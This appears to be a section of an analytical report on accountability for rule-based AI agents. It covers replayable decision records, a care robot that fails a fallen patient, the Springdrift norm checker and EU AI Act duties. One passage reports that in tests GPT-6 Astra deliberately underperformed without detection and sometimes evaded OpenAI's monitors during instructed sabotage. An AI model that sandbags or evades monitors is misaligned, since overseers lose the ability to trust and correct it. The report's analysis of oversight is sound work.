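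Judged cases can supply some of what a solver can't for rules that a machine will follow. A language model could draft the rules, and experts could then test the draft on cases with known verdicts, as Dovier and colleagues do with their encoding and past judgments. Each exception needs at least one case where it applies and one where it narrowly does not, such as a person who refuses help and a person who says nothing. Someone other than the model should choose these cases, because a model that omitted the silent person from the rule may well omit them from the test too.

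## What accountability requires and what the logical record supplies

If a care robot leaves a patient on the floor because a rule lacks an exception, a correct account of the rule is not enough. The patient will want somebody to answer for the mistake and put it right. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, survey how law, public administration and other fields understand accountability. One review they cite found 113 conceptions of it in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone, but most academic accounts share a core. One party answers to another for how it has done a task. The first party gives information about what it did, and the second questions it and then reaches a judgement, which may lead to a sanction or a remedy.

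### Answering, debating and judging

A program cannot make one party answerable to another. Suppose a hospital owns the care robot, a manufacturer built it and a contractor wrote its rules. The robot's record can include who approved each norm and each part of the ranking, if somebody enters the names. But only a law, a contract or the hospital's own procedures can give the patient a right to question those people. Businesses often assign accountability in advance with a chart that lets several people share the work on an activity but makes exactly one of them accountable for it.

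A logical record is most useful in the debate, where the system can answer "why" and "what if" questions by repeating its decision, with or without a change. These answers suit auditing better than political accountability, a distinction Cranefield and Oren report. Auditing checks accounts against clear standards, while in political accountability people may disagree about the standards themselves. A reviewer can audit whether the robot followed its ranking, but if the patient thinks the ranking was wrong, the people who chose it have to defend it.

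Judging a decision also requires a standard that the program may not contain. A solver looks for the best solution, but nobody can reasonably blame a taxi driver who estimated 20 to 30 minutes and took 25, even if 20 was possible. A hospital might likewise decide that an alert within four minutes is good enough. Somebody has to set that threshold, because the ranking only places earlier alerts above later ones.

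Cranefield and Oren list four remedies from research on public services. A logical record can contribute to each, but people have to provide them:

| Remedy | What the record contributes | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Redress | evidence of what the patient should have received | provide it, even if late |
| Sanction | the part of the decision that failed | decide who was at fault and penalise them |
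| Compensation | evidence that the decision led to the harm | value the harm and pay for it |
| Guarantee of non-repetition | old cases, to test an amended rule on | choose the amendment and adopt it |

One scholar they cite calls accountability "soft" when an institution has to give answers and "hard" when somebody can also impose a sanction or compensation. If nobody can impose either for a robot's decisions, the robot offers only soft accountability, however good its logical record is.

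Remedies can also cause new failures. In a fictional earthquake described by Cranefield and Oren, an unmapped obstacle delays a supply robot for hours. The human operator asks why it did not request a mapping flight. The robot cites a norm that allows such requests only if the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour and has the mapping drones fly more often by postponing their maintenance. A few days later several drones fail, and a supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a technician. The robot's account correctly identified the norm behind the delay but contained nothing about maintenance, so the operator has to answer for the remedy.

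### A record that can be replayed

Cranefield and Oren want an agent to keep a trace of each task. The trace contains the relevant state of the world at each decision, the options the agent considered, its reasons for the one it took, and the results. They treat the agent's general decision method as separate from the trace. A reviewer needs both to rerun a decision.

In an invented case, the care robot calls to a patient at 02:10, gets no answer and leaves her alone. At 06:00 a nurse finds her on the floor with a broken hip. A replayable record of the decision might look like this:

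| Part of the record | Entry for 02:10 |
|---|---|
| Program | version 12, with the author and approval date of every norm |
| Facts and their sources | no_answer (microphone, 02:10); in_bed (bed sensor, measured at 21:40) |
| Assumptions | asleep; in_bed rules out collapsed |
| Rejected alternative | alert, which incurs privacy_breach |
| Ranking | no breach is best, then privacy_breach, then unanswered_danger; the worst case counts |
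| Solver | version, random seed, time limit, and whether the search finished |
| Action | none |

The solver's settings matter because a replay can return a different solution. If two solutions tie, another version of the solver may return the other one, and if the robot's search ran out of time, a faster computer may find a better one. The record should therefore also contain the solution itself, so that a reviewer can tell whether a replay has reproduced it. It should store the value of each fact too, because the values in a linked database may have changed by the time of the review.

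Cranefield and Oren acknowledge that there may be no provably correct answer to how much information an agent should keep. A continuous audio recording of the patient's room would help a reviewer find out when she fell, but it would breach her privacy every night, even when nothing went wrong.

### Tracing one wrong decision

The reviewer first replays the decision unchanged. The program again chooses to do nothing, as the robot did, so the fault is not in execution.

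Next the reviewer changes one part at a time. Giving an unanswered danger a much higher weight doesn't change the decision, because no remaining explanation involves a danger. Removing the fact in_bed does change it. Both explanations of the silence are then possible, so the worst-case rule applies and the program alerts the staff. The norm and the ranking are therefore not at fault, since both work as intended once a collapse is possible.

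That leaves the sensor reading. The sensor correctly detected the patient in bed at 21:40, but then it lost its connection and the program kept using that reading. This happens automatically in a system like EVOLP/R, where each entry stands until a later one overrides it. The fault is therefore an unwritten assumption that a patient stays where the sensor last detected her. A programmer could fix it by making readings expire after a few minutes. If the record had contained only the time when the program used the reading, the reviewer would probably have blamed the sensor.

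With a different fault, the patient could have been left on the floor in the same way, but the record would have been different:

| Fault | What the record would have contained |
|---|---|
| Perception | a sensor reading from 02:10 that she was in bed, when she was already on the floor |
| Norm | a possible collapse, but no rule that required an alert |
| Ranking | a possible collapse and an available alert, with a breach of privacy ranked as worse than an unanswered danger |
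| Execution | a solution with an alert, but no message to the staff |

Replaying a decision usually identifies several changes that would have prevented the harm. A second sensor or an hourly visit from a nurse would also have helped this patient. To judge whether the lack of either was a fault, the reviewer needs to know what a careful hospital does. Cranefield and Oren compare this to a city whose storm drains can handle a flood expected once in 20 years but not one expected once in 100. After an extreme flood, the city can more easily defend its choice if other cities build to the same standard. They leave open how to represent best practice in a program and how it should change after each failure.

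### When a language model proposes and rules check

In the robot's program, the same search produces the options and chooses among them. Many newer agents divide this work. A language model proposes an action, such as sending an email, and explicit rules decide whether it may go ahead. *Springdrift*, whose fixed scale of norms came up earlier, checks proposals in four steps:

1. A language model scores the proposal on features such as tone and the exposure of internal information. The system multiplies each score by the feature's importance and expresses the total as a fraction of the maximum.
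2. If the result is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the system translates the features into norms on the side of the request.
3. Fixed axioms compare each of these norms with each of the operator's norms.
4. Eight "floor rules" turn the comparisons and the score into a verdict, which is to accept the action, revise it or block it.

The last two steps involve no language model, and the system keeps a trail of every axiom and rule that applied, so a reviewer can repeat those steps exactly. But the verdict also depends on the scores. In one of the paper's examples, a draft email that exposes internal links and system details scores 64 out of 125, or 0.51, and a floor rule blocks it because the limit for emails is 0.50. If the model had given the email's tone a 3 instead of a 4, the total would have been 61, or 0.49, and that floor rule would not have applied. The trail would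 be correct in both cases, but it contains no reason for scoring the tone a 4.

Seamus Brady, who built the system, tested the axioms on all 7,056 pairs of possible norms. Every pair had a result, each pair always gave the same result, and making a norm stronger never weakened its position. These properties are useful, but as the paper acknowledges, they don't show that the system makes safe decisions.

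The paper's own examples also apply the second floor rule in opposite ways. In the first, somebody asks the agent to send a client a report that the operator has not reviewed. The operator's legal norm outranks the request, so the rule blocks it. In the other, somebody asks for research on European AI regulation. The operator's legal norm outranks this request too, but this time, according to the paper, the rule applies only when a request overrides a legal norm, so the research goes ahead. Both trails contain the same axiom about higher-level norms. A trail that lists only rule names is therefore incomplete without the exact version of the program that interpreted them.

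Even a complete trail documents only the check, not why the language model proposed that email or what else it might have proposed. A solver's record can include the alternatives the solver rejected, but the model may never generate the better ones. *Springdrift* also logs every language model call and tool use, so a reviewer can see the model's inputs and outputs, but not how one led to the other.

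The logs can have gaps too. The evidence comes from one deployment with one operator, over 19 working days in March 2026. During that time, some finished work stayed in the log as "pending" with no recorded computation, although the agent had used its tools. In April, a bug that the operator found and fixed made the check on outgoing messages reject everything, including one-word acknowledgements. Each rejection by itself might have looked like a strict application of the rules, so a reviewer also has to look for patterns across many decisions.

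### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, in a chain of thought. This text may not fully explain the model's proposal, because it can leave out something that influenced the action. A logic program, by contrast, reaches its conclusion through its derivation, so a reviewer can remove a necessary step and see that the conclusion no longer follows.

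Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* mentions a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a language model released on 3 September 2026, supports that concern by reporting that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

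Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. They show that the reasoning can mislead a reviewer, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra is better aligned overall than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the written reasoning, less incriminating reasoning would also mean fewer flags. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

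An investigator can use a model's written reasoning to decide where to look, but the reasoning needs independent support. A designer could require the model to submit each proposal with the facts and assumptions that justify it, in a form that can be checked against the rules. The record would then contain a justification for each action, even if it did not explain how the model came to propose that action.

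This would still leave the choice among permissible actions unexplained. A model that always proposed whichever permissible treatment earned the hospital the most money would pass every check. An auditor could detect this pattern only by comparing many proposals.

### Logging and explanation in EU law

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires both logging and explanation, mainly for "high-risk" systems. These systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Annex I lists laws on products, such as medical devices, that may contain AI.

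Article 12, *Record-keeping*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation. None of these purposes clearly requires a record detailed enough to replay a decision. A log of when the care robot issued alerts and when its sensors failed might be enough, even if it omitted the ranking and the rejected alternatives.

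Article 86 gives anyone seriously affected by an individual decision the right to ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organisations, points out that the right also covers decisions in which a human took part. This is broader than the rule on automated decisions in the EU's data protection law, which covers only decisions made solely by a machine. But Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A benefit claimant could rely on it, but the care robot's patient might not be able to, because the robot would more likely count as a product.

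The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems but left Article 86 unchanged. The dates now in force are:

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Explanation of individual decisions | 2 August 2026 |
| Logging for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging for the products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent requirements for machinery, under its own regulation | by 2 August 2028 |
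| Compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The right to an explanation has therefore applied since August, but it may have little effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk for the uses in Annex III do not apply until December 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date, other than those intended for public authorities, are also exempt unless their design changes significantly. As written, this exemption covers everything in the Act except its bans on certain practices, so it seems to include the duty to explain. It also covers new units of an old model, so a company could keep selling an unchanged system for years without adding logs.

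The 2026 regulation lists symbolic and knowledge-based systems first among the technologies that official assessors may be qualified to examine, so using explicit rules does not in itself exempt a system.

### An ethical agent or a tool

People disagree about whether a system that follows encoded norms is an ethical agent or a tool that carries out its designers' judgements. The case for calling it a tool is that people supplied all of its value judgements, including the norms, the exceptions and the ranking. A penalty also means nothing to the robot. If the hospital could pass the blame to the robot, there would be nobody to compensate the patient.

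On the other hand, the designers wrote only general rules, and the program derived the action in her case, which they may never have imagined. The program can also give reasons and refuse an order. Cranefield and Oren mention a philosophical view that someone is responsible for an action if it is connected to their capacity for evaluative judgement in a way that opens them to demands for justification. A robot that weighs a patient's privacy against her safety and can defend the result seems to meet at least part of this condition.

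*Springdrift* makes a related case for an "Artificial Retainer", a system with lasting memory and defined authority that works for a particular person. It compares such a system to a guide dog that refuses to lead its handler into traffic. The system could refuse instructions within its field, but it would have to give reasons, and the person could overrule it. The comparison fits the paper's own software poorly, because a guide dog judges the traffic for itself, whereas the software follows norms in a file that the operator writes and the software cannot change while it runs. When the software refuses a request from its operator, it is enforcing the operator's earlier instructions against a later one.

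A human clerk does not write the rules either, and people get most of their values from parents and teachers, so it is fair to object to any argument that relies only on where the norms came from. But a clerk can recognise that a rule is unjust and say so, even if no other rule tells her to. The programs described so far can revise their conclusions, and some can learn new rules from cases that people have judged. Horty's variable priorities even allow a program to reason about which norm matters more. None of these programs can judge that the standards it started with are wrong and reject them for that reason. They are tools if ethical agency requires this ability, though they may be agents of a limited kind if it requires only action for reasons.

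Cranefield and Oren ask the more practical question of what software would need to take part in accountability. It would have to keep a trace, answer questions about it, and ask other agents for their accounts. Software could do all this without deserving blame. Even if the care robot could explain at 06:00 why it did not call anyone at 02:10, the hospital would still owe the patient an apology and the cost of her treatment.
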